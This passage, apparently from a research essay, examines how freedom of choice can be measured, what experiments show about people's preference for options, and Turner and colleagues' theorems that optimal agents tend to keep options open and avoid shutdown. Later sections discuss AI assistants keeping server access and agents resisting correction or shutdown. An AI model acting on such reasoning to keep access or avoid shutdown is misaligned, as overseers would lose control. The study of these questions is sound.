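Pattanaik and Xu themselves raised one of the main difficulties with counting options. Someone who can travel by blue car gains little freedom from also having a red car available. But the first axiom makes having only the train equal to having only the red car, and independence keeps them equal when the blue car is added to both. "Train or blue car" therefore offers no more freedom than "red car or blue car", and a choice among three colours of car offers more freedom than a choice between a car and a train.

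Counting both cars as a single option requires a rule for when two options are the same. Carter distinguishes actions by where and when they take place, which avoids judging their value. *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity* challenges this approach. A more varied set of options seems to offer more freedom, but variety depends on whether the options differ significantly, and people's values affect which differences they find significant.

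Counting options also implies that three bad options offer as much freedom as three good ones. Sen rejected the first axiom for this reason. He imagined wanting to walk home from the office, and compared being allowed only to walk with being allowed only to hop home on one leg. He thought it absurd to say that he had the same effective freedom in both cases. It is also not obvious that someone who can already walk home gains any freedom from being allowed to hop.

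We could try to fix this by counting only the options that a reasonable person might want. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden (1982) call an option significant if at least one reasonable person in the agent's position would prefer it to everything else on the menu. This leads to a contradiction if we accept three principles that seem natural: adding a significant option increases freedom, adding an insignificant one makes no difference, and two menus with one option each offer equal freedom because neither offers a choice. Suppose that every reasonable person would rather walk than hop. Then "walk or hop" offers more freedom than "hop", because walking is significant, but only as much as "walk", because hopping is insignificant. It follows that "walk" offers more freedom than "hop", which contradicts the third principle, so we have to give up one of the three.

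Which one to give up depends on why choice matters. Sugden pointed out that a person choosing among three equally attractive careers has to think hard, and that adding a fourth, obviously better career would make the decision easy. The fourth career could make her choice less valuable if choice matters because it exercises her judgment, but it makes her choice more valuable if choice matters because it gives her access to good lives.

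### Repairs to the ranking

Clemens Puppe (1996) called an option *essential* to a menu if the menu would offer less freedom without it. In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu use this idea to compare any two menus. They combine the menus, find the options that are essential to the combination, and give the higher rank to the menu that contributed more of them. In one of their examples, an agent can only tell whether an option is at least as good as the status quo. Options worse than the status quo are essential only when nothing better is available. When a menu of three good options is combined with a menu of three bad ones, only the good options are essential, so the good menu ranks higher.

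If every option is always essential, Puppe and Xu's rule ranks menus by how many options they contain. If each menu has only one essential option, the rule ranks menus by their best item. Between these extremes, it can produce circular rankings. Suppose that three toy pianos are essential to any menu without a real piano, but not to a menu with one, while two different books are always essential. The toy pianos beat the books by three to two, and the books beat the real piano by two to one. But the real piano beats the toys, because it is the only essential option when they are combined. The driver in Omohundro's talk has similarly circular preferences. Puppe and Xu show that their rule avoids such problems only in quite restrictive conditions, and conclude that a ranking of freedom needs more information than which options are essential.

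*Notes on Effective Freedom* compares menus using a collection of possible preferences. One menu offers at least as much effective freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference in the collection. If the collection contains only the agent's actual preference, unchosen options have no value. With other collections, one can extend the approach to rank menus by their number of options. So which unused options matter depends largely on which preferences are considered.

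In *Ranking Opportunity Sets*, Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (1994) study rankings of menus that take account of both freedom and the agent's preferences over individual options. One simple ranking compares the best item on each menu first and uses the number of options only to break ties. An agent that ranked menus this way would keep an unused option if doing so made the outcome no worse, but it would not accept even a slightly worse outcome for a thousand more options. Its options would have no intrinsic value in the sense defined earlier, since it would give up nothing for them. An agent that compared the number of options first would accept any loss in the outcome to gain one more option. To value options to a moderate degree, an agent has to be able to trade them against outcomes.

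Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe (2002) developed a theory of diversity that deals with near-duplicates. They give a weight to each attribute that an option might have, and value a menu by adding up the weights of all the attributes that at least one of its options has. Suppose that being a car has a weight of 5, being red 1, being blue 1, and being a train 6. Then:

| Menu | Attributes | Value |
|---|---|---|
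| Blue car | car, blue | 6 |
| Train | train | 6 |
| Blue car or red car | car, blue, red | 7 |
| Blue car or train | car, blue, train | 12 |

Adding the red car to a menu that has the blue car raises the menu's value by only 1, because the menu already includes a car. Adding the train instead raises it by 6. This ranking violates independence, since the train and the red car rank equally on their own, but the train ranks higher once the blue car is added to each.

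The weights could reflect what the agent cares about, what a reasonable person might care about, physical differences, or the chance that the agent will need something with a given attribute. The formula has the same form as Kreps's, with attributes in place of possible future tastes, so a ranking that looks like a love of variety might equally come from uncertainty about what the agent will want.

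### Freedom and power over others

Most of this literature assumes that one person chooses from a fixed menu. In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2026) extend this work to procedures in which the outcome depends on what several people say they want, such as votes and systems for assigning goods. They consider procedures in which nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences. A person's menu is the set of outcomes she could bring about by changing her report while everybody else's stays the same. In a vote between yes and no, her menu contains both outcomes if her vote is decisive, and only one if it isn't.

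They distinguish a person's *freedom*, which is her menu of outcomes for herself, from her *power over others*, which is her menu of outcomes for them. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cat choose offices in that order, and that Ben and Cat both like office A best, then B, then C. Ann can take any of the three offices, so her freedom is 3. Her choice also determines what the others get:

| Ann takes | Ben gets | Cat gets |
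|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
| B | A | C |
| C | A | B |

There are three possible results for the other two, so her power over them is also 3. Basteck and Lojkine prove that the two numbers are equal whenever any change a person makes to her own outcome also changes somebody else's, and vice versa. Even if Ann does not care where Ben and Cat work, keeping all three offices open to herself means keeping the power to decide which offices are left for them.

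They compare menus by counting outcomes when neither menu contains the other. Two outcomes count as one for a person if she would be indifferent between them under every preference she could have. A red car and a blue car therefore count as two if the colour of her car would matter to her under even one possible preference.

They also show that, when any outcome could be somebody's favourite, one procedure gives a person at least as good an outcome as another, whatever everyone wants, if and only if it always gives her at least as large a menu. Someone who cared only about outcomes would therefore also have reason to favour the procedure with the larger menus, so her support for it would not show that she valued freedom as an end.

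### What an agent would have to settle

An agent cannot simply value "more options" for their own sake. Its preferences must determine which options count, how far similar options count separately, and how quickly the value of further options declines. One way to write such preferences is

*V*(A) = max{*u*(*x*) : *x* ∈ A} + *k* × *f*(A)

Here *u*(*x*) is the utility of taking option *x*, *f*(A) measures how much choice menu A offers, and *k* is how much the agent cares about having a choice. If *k* is zero, the agent judges the menu only by its best option.

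The choice of *f* can depend on more than the options on the menu. Two people may both be unable to become professional footballers, one because of an injury and the other because the state bars people of her race from playing. Many people would say the second has lost more freedom, but a ranking based only on menus rates them equally. Similarly, an agent might mind losing an option only when somebody takes it away.

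How an agent counts similar options affects what it would be willing to return. Suppose it has two accounts that give it the same access to a server. If it counts them as separate options, it would give something up to keep both. If it values only the different things the accounts let it do, it could return either one, because the other lets it do the same things.

The rate of decline determines whether the liberal repugnant conclusion follows. The next table compares three rules for a menu of *n* equally distinct options, with *k* = 1. The last column gives the number of worthless options needed to outweigh one option worth 10.

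| Rule for *f* | Value of the second option | Value of the tenth option | Worthless options needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* − 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| log₂ *n* | 1 | 0.15 | 1,025 |
| 2 × (1 − 1/*n*) | 1 | 0.02 | no number is enough |

With the logarithm, each further option adds less value than the one before, but the total still grows without limit. The logarithm is also the basis of a measure called empowerment. Under the last rule, the value of having a choice never reaches 2, so no number of worthless options can make up for losing the one worth 10. An agent with that rule would give up its tenth option for a very small gain, but it would resist losing its second as strongly as an agent that simply counts its options.

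## Telling the two motives apart, and what experiments on people found

An observer who knows only how an agent ranks menus cannot tell whether it wants options as insurance or for their own sake, because both motives can produce the same ranking. An example with three options proves this.

### Why a ranking of menus is not enough

Call the options *x*, *y* and *z*. Kreps's formula values a menu by taking the utility of its best option in each possible state and adding these utilities up. Suppose there are three states, and the agent needs only *x* in the first, only *y* in the second and only *z* in the third. Let the utility *u* be 1 when an option is the one needed and 0 when it is not.

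In the state where the agent needs *x*, the best item on menu A is worth 1 if A contains *x* and 0 if it doesn't. The same goes for *y* and *z*. Each option on the menu therefore adds exactly 1 to the total:

*V*(A) = Σₛ max{*u*(*a*, *s*) : *a* ∈ A} = the number of options in A

| Menu | If it needs *x* | If it needs *y* | If it needs *z* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *x* or *y* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
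| *x*, *y* or *z* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

An agent that thinks the three states equally likely has an expected utility of one third of the total, so the order of the menus doesn't change. This agent cares only about getting what it will need. Another agent might have no needs in mind and just count its options, as in Pattanaik and Xu's ranking. The two agents agree about every pair of menus, so asking which of two menus they prefer will never tell them apart. The proof works for any finite number of options.

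Lotteries, which Dekel and colleagues used to identify an agent's possible tastes, do not solve the problem. Suppose an agent values, for its own sake, how reliably it could bring about each outcome if it tried. It scores a menu by adding up the highest probability available for each outcome. A menu with *x* and a coin toss between *y* and *z* scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. The agent that wants insurance gives this menu the same score, because it gets 1 if it needs *x*, an average of 0.5 if it needs *y*, and an average of 0.5 if it needs *z*.

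An observer can't identify the motive from price alone either. As with the server access, an agent may pay a high price because it values the option itself, or because it thinks it is more likely to need the option than the observer supposes.

### Watching what the agent later chooses

Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, therefore suppose that an observer sees two things: which menu the agent picks, and how often it later takes each item on that menu. They state a condition that connects the two:

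If adding option *p* to menu A makes the menu strictly better, the agent must choose *p* from the larger menu with a probability above zero.

Someone who pays extra for a restaurant that serves both steak and salad must sometimes order each of them. Under this condition, "availability per se is not desirable".

The converse can fail when there are ties, because an agent may sometimes choose *p* without *p* improving the menu. A person with two identical mugs may drink from either, yet lose nothing if one breaks. Ahn and Sarver therefore use a weaker condition, which says that *p* must have improved the menu if the agent would still sometimes choose it after slight changes to *p* and to everything else on the menu. They proved that, given the usual assumptions about each kind of choice, an agent meets both conditions exactly when a single list of possible tastes explains both the menus it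 picks and the items it takes. The frequency of its choices then reveals how likely each taste is, so an observer can work out how much is at stake under each one.

An agent that pays for *y* but always takes *x* breaks the first condition. Ahn and Sarver remark that an agent which at first seems to allow for tastes that never appear later may have "a pure preference for freedom of choice", but they leave that case for future work. They also mention that the agent may simply have mispredicted its tastes. A person who always orders steak may have expected to want salad on some evenings. Her later choices show that she did not use the option, but not whether she thought she would.

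The test can also fail in the other direction. The agent that only counts its options has no favourite among them, so it might pick one at random each time and end up using them all. It would then look like the agent that wants insurance.

The condition is hard to check in practice because it concerns probabilities, and an observer has only a record of what happened. In the earlier example of the AI assistant with administrator access to a server, if there is a 2% chance each week of a fault that the assistant would repair, the chance that a whole year passes without a fault is 0.98⁵², or about 35%. An observer would have to wait 149 weeks, nearly three years, before the chance of an empty record fell below 5%. If the chance of a fault were one in a thousand each year, the wait would be about 3,000 years. Most records of options that an agent holds against rare events will therefore show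 no use, whatever the agent's motive.

### Changing what the agent believes and what it pays

The observer can avoid the wait by giving the agent credible information that it will not need the option. If the agent in the proof learns for certain that it will need *x*, it no longer needs *y* and *z* as insurance and would exchange both for any gain, however small, whereas the agent that counts its options would still give something up to keep them.

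The test must require the agent to give something up to keep the option. Otherwise, an agent with neither motive may keep it out of inertia. By varying how much the agent must give up, the observer can find *W*, the most it would give up, and then see how *W* changes as the agent becomes less likely to need the option.

Suppose an engineer tells three assistants that there is a 2% chance of a fault. Repairing the fault at once would be worth 5 more than leaving it overnight. Each assistant would give up as much as 0.4 to keep its access. The first assumes that engineers always understate risks by a factor of four. The second adds six percentage points to any risk they report. The third believes the engineer but also values the access itself at 0.3.

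| What the engineer tells them | Multiplies the risk by four | Adds six points | Values access itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of a fault | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1% chance of a fault | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| No chance of a fault | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| No chance, and somebody else could repair it just as fast | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Lowering the stated risk identifies the assistant that multiplies that risk, but it doesn't separate the suspicious assistant from the one that values access for its own sake, because a fixed amount of disbelief changes the price in the same way as a fixed amount of intrinsic value. Those two differ only in the last row, where having access no longer affects the result. The suspicious assistant still thinks there may be a fault, but it no longer matters who repairs it, so only the other assistant still values access.

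The agent also has to believe that the substitute works, so a good experiment lets the agent see it work. The experiments below differ a good deal in how closely they match the last row of the table.

### Do people use the options they pay for?

Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, tested Ahn and Sarver's conditions on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. The workers added pairs of three-digit numbers. A "low" contract paid $0.20 for 20 correct sums, a "high" contract paid $0.40 for 50, and a "flexible" contract let the worker stop at either target. Everyone worked once under each contract and then made a series of choices between them, with small side payments to measure the strength of their preferences.

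Of the 239 participants, 124 passed basic attention checks. Among these, 35% would give up at least a cent to have the flexible contract rather than either of the others, while only 6% preferred fewer options. If people had answered at random, between 6% and 17% would have appeared to want flexibility, so carelessness does not explain the result.

People who would pay for an option were also more likely to use it. Among those who would pay to add the 20-sum target to the high contract, 37% had stopped at 20 when they worked under the flexible contract, against 9% of those who would not pay. For the 50-sum target, the figures were 77% and 42%. People would pay an average of 3.9 cents to add the lower target when it required 20 sums and 5.4 cents when it required only 5, whereas someone who only counted targets would have paid the same for both.

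In a further experiment, Dean and McNeill added uncertainty themselves. Workers needed to complete either 30 or 70 sums to earn the higher payment, with equal chances, and found out which only after choosing a contract. Of the 61 people who passed the checks, 41% wanted flexibility in this case, compared with 23% when they knew the target was 30 and 16% when they knew it was 70. So uncertainty about the target was a cause of their wish for options, as the insurance explanation predicts.

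None of this excludes a smaller intrinsic motive. Each person worked under the flexible contract only once, so Dean and McNeill could compare groups but could not estimate how often any individual would use an option. In the group that paid for the 20-sum target, 63% did not use it on the one occasion when they could. They may have wanted it for days when they had less energy, or some of them may have liked having it there. Fear of running out of time before reaching 50 sums seems an unlikely reason for wanting the lower target, because only 5% of the relevant work periods came close to the time limit without reaching 50.

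### Paying to keep doors open

The contracts in that experiment offered options that people had good reason to want. *Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004) studied options of little or no use, using a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. Players had a fixed number of clicks. Each click inside a room earned a small random sum, and moving to another room used up a click without earning anything. For some players, the doors always stayed open. For others, a door shrank by one fifteenth with each click made elsewhere and vanished after 15 clicks of neglect. A single click on a shrinking door restored it to full size.

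In the first experiment, 157 people each had 100 clicks, and all three rooms paid 3 cents a click on average. Players whose doors could vanish changed rooms an average of 16.7 times, compared with 7.5 times for players with permanent doors. The first group gave up 14% of what they could have earned by staying in one room, and the second group gave up 8%. The first group still changed rooms more often than the second in the last ten clicks, when there was hardly any time left to benefit from an open door.

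Both groups could relieve boredom by changing rooms, so boredom alone does not explain the difference, though a shrinking door may give a bored player something to do. Uncertainty about the payoffs could explain a good part of it. The players did not know that the rooms paid the same on average, and anyone who wants to keep comparing three rooms has to visit them more often if they might vanish.

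Shin and Ariely therefore gave some of the 105 players in their next experiment a practice round, and told others that the three averages were identical. Players with this information changed rooms less overall, but the difference in room changes between vanishing and permanent doors did not shrink detectably. When doors could vanish, players also more often entered a room, clicked once and went straight back. Such a trip uses three clicks to observe one more payoff, which is a poor way to learn.

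This evidence against ignorance as the main cause is not conclusive. With six groups of about 18 people each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of information. Also, the players who knew that the averages were equal did not know which room had the widest spread of payoffs, so a player who liked to gamble still had a reason to look for it.

Another possibility is that players overlooked the cost, because losing a click is less noticeable than losing money. In an experiment with 86 people, some paid an explicit 3 cents each time they changed rooms, on top of the lost click. They averaged 6.7 changes, against 10.8 for those who weren't charged, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Vanishing doors still led to far more changes than permanent ones (13.3 against 5.4). Shin and Ariely say the charge doubled the price of a change, but their list of payoffs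 puts the average click in this experiment at 10 cents. If so, the price rose by only 30%, which makes this a rather mild test of whether people would keep paying as the price went up.

Their last experiment comes closest to the bottom row of the assistants' table. The 91 players now had rooms that paid averages of 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents. Some players could press a button that brought back a vanished door and took them into its room.

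| Condition | Average number of room changes |
|---|---|
| Doors never vanish | 6.1 |
| Doors vanish for good | 12.8 |
| Doors vanish, free to bring back | 10.4 |
| Doors vanish, 6 cents to bring back | 13.0 |
| Doors vanish, 30 cents to bring back | 12.1 |

A door that a player can bring back for free gives her the same options as a door that never vanishes. Because she can undo its loss, she doesn't need to protect it, however uncertain she is about the rooms, or worry about regretting the loss. Yet players in this condition changed rooms significantly more often than players with permanent doors, and not significantly less than players whose doors vanished for good. Insurance cannot explain this if the players understood and trusted the button. But a typical group had fewer than 20 people, so a few players who misunderstood the button, or who kept shrinking doors from vanishing out of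 habit, could have produced the same result.

Shin and Ariely conclude that people dislike losing an option more than they enjoy having many to choose from. This still counts as intrinsic value in the sense used here, since the players gave up more money than the option added to their expected earnings. But they placed this value on options they already had. A person with this motive might refuse to return a key and never think of asking for a new one, so the motive would favour keeping options over acquiring them.

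Later door games confirm the basic effect and suggest that beliefs account for part of it. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, used nine options and varied how much their payoffs differed. People gave up inferior options more readily when they could easily tell which ones were inferior. Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, had 63 students play slot machines in three imaginary casinos. The payouts were stable in all three, but according to rumour, one casino's machines paid more the longer a player stayed, another's paid less, and the third's paid the same throughout.

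In the casino with the reputation for stability, students changed rooms 5.5 times when the rooms were permanent and 8.9 times when neglected rooms would close. Each change meant missing one payoff out of about a hundred, so the threat of closure cost them roughly 3% of their earnings. The threat had a much larger effect where students expected the machines to run down, and so had most reason to want alternatives. It had a smaller effect, but still some, where they expected the machines to improve.

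Neth and colleagues suggest that behavior that looks irrational in the laboratory may be a sensible adaptation to environments where resources run out. Their result shows that experimenters cannot assume people believe a game is as simple as it is. It does not settle whether the students also had an intrinsic motive, because the rooms did pay different amounts and the students had no free way to reopen one that had closed.

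### Wanting to be the one who decides

People may also care about who makes a decision, apart from how many alternatives there are. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured this separately from what the decision earns. A participant could choose a project and the effort that went into it, or leave both choices to a partner. She named the lowest effort by the partner at which she would hand over the decision. At that level, she should value keeping the decision and handing it over equally, and each option amounts to a lottery with known chances and payments. The experimenters later offered her the same lotteries with no decision attached and asked how much certain money each was worth to her.

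Suppose the lottery from keeping the decision is worth 100 to her, and the lottery from handing it over is worth 115. If only the payments mattered to her, the two amounts would be equal. The difference of 15 is what she demanded for giving up the right to decide. By this measure, a large majority of participants placed a positive value on the right to decide.

Attitudes to risk cannot explain the difference, because each participant priced both lotteries. Hidden uncertainty about the payoffs cannot explain it either, because participants knew the chances. A habit of asking for a little too much in any bargain could explain it, if that habit affected the effort participants demanded but not the prices they later put on the lotteries. The experiment also differs from holding an option without using it, because participants who kept the decision went on to make it.

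David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler (2014) used a quiz to measure what they call the "control premium". Participants chose whether to bet that they themselves would answer a question correctly or that a partner would. The experimenters also asked them separately to estimate the chances of a correct answer. Based on those estimates, participants would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves in 56% of the decisions, but they did so in 65%. On average, they gave up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to keep control. Because the calculation uses participants' own estimates, overconfidence could explain the premium only if they were more confident when betting than when estimating. Participants may also have enjoyed betting on themselves, which has little to do with having more options.

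A person who pays to keep control of a decision may want to affect other people, to prevent other people from affecting her, or to rely on herself. Letting a machine decide should satisfy someone who only wanted to be free of other people's influence, but not someone who wanted to rely on herself.

Researchers who have separated these motives in experiments disagree about which one matters. Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel found that a dislike of interference contributed more to the value of decision rights than a wish for freedom or power. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, also found that people in France and Japan valued control intrinsically, but self-reliance was the only significant motive in either country. Elena Pikulina and Chloe Tergiman, by contrast, found that a substantial fraction of participants in a game accepted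 a lower payment in return for the power to determine what somebody else received, even though that power brought no other benefit.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A motive that is strong in a minority of people can be too weak on average to show up in a comparison between groups. People may also want power more when an experiment offers it by itself than when it comes as part of the right to manage a project. Pikulina and Tergiman's result is the most worrying of the three for anyone who has to take power back, because a promise to leave the holder alone should work on someone who only dislikes interference but would not satisfy someone who wants to affect others.

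### Pigeons, jam and the wish to have fewer options

Shin and Ariely mention that even pigeons seem to like flexibility, citing experiments by the psychologist Charles Catania (1975). The pigeons could work towards either of two situations. In one they had a free choice between two keys, either of which could produce food when pecked. In the other only one key could. The food came on the same schedule in both, but the birds pecked more to reach the free choice.

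Pigeons cannot misread instructions or try to please the experimenter, so the experiment rules out two explanations that are hard to rule out with people. But the pigeons may still prefer two keys as insurance, since a second source of food helps in the wild if the first one fails, and they have no way of knowing that the keys are reliable. Natural selection could also have produced pigeons that prefer two keys however reliable the keys are. That preference would have evolved because options are useful, but the pigeons would have it even when the options were not useful to them.

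Some evidence points the other way. In an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000), a shop offered customers either 6 or 24 jams to taste. About 30% of those who stopped at the small display later bought a jam, compared with 3% of those who stopped at the large one. Later studies often failed to find such an effect. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues (2010) combined 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, though results varied widely.

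People can buy less jam without preferring a shorter menu, so a more direct test is whether they will pay to have fewer options. In *Money. For nothing?*, the number of options significantly affected whether people paid to avoid choosing altogether (44 participants), but had no significant effect on whether they paid to make the set smaller (45 participants). These results are more consistent with a dislike of the work of choosing than with a dislike of the options themselves, though samples this small could easily miss an effect.

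The effort of choosing makes it harder to measure intrinsic value from prices. *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) uses a single parameter to capture both the benefits and the drawbacks of a larger menu, so one model can describe agents that seek options and agents that avoid them. An experimenter likewise observes only the net value. If a diner values having a twentieth dish on the menu at 0.2 for its own sake, but would give up 0.2 to avoid the effort of reading about it, she will pay nothing to add it, just like someone who does not value options at all.

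## Theorems that keeping options open is optimal for most goals

The best-known formal argument that AI systems would hold on to power comes from theorems that Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They proved that in many environments, the best course of action for most goals keeps options open. The agents in these theorems know exactly what they want and how their world works, so they don't need options as insurance. The theorems also don't assume that agents value options for their own sake. The reason keeping options open is still optimal depends on what "most goals" means.

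### Decisions in steps

A *Markov decision process* is a mathematical model of an agent that acts in a series of steps. It consists of *states*, which are the situations the agent can be in, and the *actions* it can take. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. In Pac-Man, where the player steers a character through a maze and avoids ghosts, a state is everything on the screen and the actions are the directions the character can move.

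A *reward function* gives each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. The *discount rate*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.5, each step of delay halves a reward's value. An agent with γ close to 1 cares almost as much about distant rewards as about immediate ones. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and it is *optimal* if no other policy collects more reward after discounting.

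Suppose a robot starts at a junction on a railway. The left track runs past a signal to a single station. The right track runs to a fork, where the robot can choose among *k* stations. It can't reverse, and it stays for good at the first station it reaches.

### POWER

Let *V*\*(*s*, γ) be the total discounted reward that an agent collects if it starts in state *s* and acts optimally. This measures how well the agent can do at one goal. To measure how well it could do at goals in general, Turner and colleagues take an average over many reward functions. They call the result *POWER*, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word:

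POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward of the present state, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution. The formula leaves out *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in that state and can't change that reward. Multiplying by (1 − γ) / γ turns the total into an average per step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

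Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A robot at the signal will end up at the one station ahead, whose reward averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. A robot at the fork can go to the best of *k* stations. The highest of *k* such rewards averages *k*/(*k* + 1), so its POWER is 2/3 with two stations and 9/10 with nine.

POWER assumes that the agent can find the best policy, which is often unrealistic, as it was for the person facing a dozen soldiers. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version that depends on which policies the agent can work out. Suppose an environment has five final states, with random rewards as before. An agent that moves at random has POWER of 1/2, one that knows how to reach three of the final states has 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five has 5/6. An agent can thus gain power by learning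 how to reach more states, without acquiring anything.

### What "most" means

With random rewards, each of the robot's *k* + 1 stations is equally likely to be the best. If the robot is very patient, almost all of its reward comes from the station where it ends up, so going right is optimal with probability *k*/(*k* + 1). With nine stations on the right, that is 90%. This proportion of goals equals the POWER at the fork, which is an average reward, only because the rewards are uniformly distributed. If the robot cares only about the next step, the probability that going right is optimal drops to 50%, because the robot compares only the reward at the signal with the reward at the fork.

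Real goals are not independent random numbers, so Turner and colleagues also prove results that do not depend on any particular distribution. They take a reward function and consider every way of reassigning its numbers to the states. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man that can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or he survives and gets either a cherry or an apple. If the rewards are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them:

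| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Pac-Man should survive under four of the six. We could start with any other three numbers, and survival would never lose this vote.

An action "tends to be optimal" compared with another if it wins or ties such a vote whatever reward function we start with. The vote gives every permutation equal weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that in practice an agent may be more likely to have some of them as its goal than others.

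### The main result

Their central proposition compares two actions that an agent could take in its present state. Call them *wide* and *narrow*. For each policy, we record how often the agent would visit each state, with later visits discounted. Suppose that, by swapping some states in pairs, we can turn every record that begins with the narrow action into a record that begins with the wide one. In other words, the future after the wide action contains a copy of the future after the narrow action. Then, for every discount rate:

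- The wide action tends to lead to at least as much POWER, provided the agent cannot return to its present state after taking the narrow action.
- The wide action tends to be optimal compared with the narrow one, provided the agent can reach the states that lie beyond the two actions only by taking one of them now, or an action with the same effect.

The tendency is strict, meaning the reverse claim is false, if the wide action also allows an option that has no counterpart in the copy and would be the single best one under some reward function.

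The robot meets these conditions. We can swap the signal with the fork, and the left station with any one station on the right. If a reward function makes going left better, swapping its rewards in the same way produces one that makes going right better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour going right as favour going left. With two or more stations on the right, more favour going right.

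These conditions are hard to satisfy, because even one extra step on a route can spoil the copy. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a broader result for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Such agents tend to end up in the larger of two similar sets of final situations. Shutdown is a single final situation that the agent can never leave, so if the agent could settle in several others instead, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

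This result is about where agents end up, and it does not always predict what they will avoid on the way. A robot in a room tends not to spend eternity at one particular spot on the floor, but it may well stop there for a while. Shutdown is different because the robot cannot leave it. The theory also predicts some harmless behavior. For example, an optimal robot crossing a room tends not to break a vase straight away, since it could not then choose a future in which the vase is whole.

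### When more POWER is a detour

The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal agents tend to seek it. Turner and colleagues show this with an environment in which one action leads to POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

The following layout gives the same three numbers. Three villages lie along a one-way road, and a patient traveller can settle for good in any of them. The main road enters the first village, and a shortcut goes directly to the second. The villages' rewards are random, as before.

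| | Main road | Short cut |
|---|---|---|
| Villages still available on arrival | 3 | 2 |
| POWER on arrival | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Chance that this route is optimal | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The main road is the better choice only if the first village is the best of the three. Otherwise, going through it just delays the traveller's arrival somewhere better. The proposition does not apply here because the main road adds a stop, so the main-road future does not contain a copy of the short-cut future.

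POWER can differ from the vote because it depends on how much is at stake under each reward function. The main road is much better for a minority of travellers, while the short cut is slightly better for the majority. Turner and colleagues compare this to the difference between a mean and a median.

In this environment, an optimal traveller who is certain to settle in the third village takes the short cut, giving up the first village to arrive one step sooner. If she also valued open options for their own sake, she would have some reason to take the main road instead.

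### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli showed that the tendency does not depend on optimality. They consider any procedure that picks an outcome based on some settings, such as a utility function. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings make it pick from the first set, rearranging those settings makes it pick from the second. If *n* different rearrangements always do this and never produce the same settings twice, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first.

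Pac-Man is retargetable from death to fruit if he picks the outcome with the highest utility. He is also retargetable if he picks one of the three outcomes at random, or if he has a setting from one to six and dies only when it is one. He isn't retargetable if he always runs into the ghost whatever his settings are. Turner and Tadepalli argue that a training process can be retargetable too, with the reward function as its setting and the trained system's behaviour as its result. They speculate that as training methods become more useful, they will become more retargetable, and so more likely to produce systems that seek power.

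The random Pac-Man survives two times out of three because there are more ways to end up alive than dead. It therefore meets the definition of tending to seek power. But it has no goals, so it doesn't want to survive, either as a means or as an end. A tendency of this kind is not evidence of a motive.

Turner (2022) concluded in his doctoral thesis that, because most goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". He has since come to think that his first result has little relevance to real systems, and that optimal policies are a misleading way to think about AI risk. He thinks only the second paper might apply to realistic agents. Real systems are almost never optimal, and in anything like the real world an optimal policy would be impossibly complex. The first paper also treats the reward function as the agent's goal, but in practice rewards adjust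 a system's internal workings during training, and the resulting system need not be trying to obtain reward.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore suppose that an agent has learned one of the goals for which its behaviour in training was optimal. There can be many such goals. For example, researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" both fit its behaviour in training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

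Now suppose that the agent finds itself in a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on, and that every state it can reach from there is also new. Rearranging the rewards of these new states does not affect how well a goal fits the training. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Take a goal under which shutting down is optimal. The agent collects the reward for the shutdown state only once.
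2. If it carries on, it can reach various states that it could return to again and again. If the agent is patient enough, shutting down can be optimal only if the shutdown state has a higher reward than any of these.
3. Swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of one of the repeatable states. Carrying on is now better, because the agent can collect the higher reward repeatedly.
4. If there are *n* repeatable states, there are *n* such swaps, and each leads to a different goal. So for every goal that makes the agent shut down, there are at least *n* that make it carry on.

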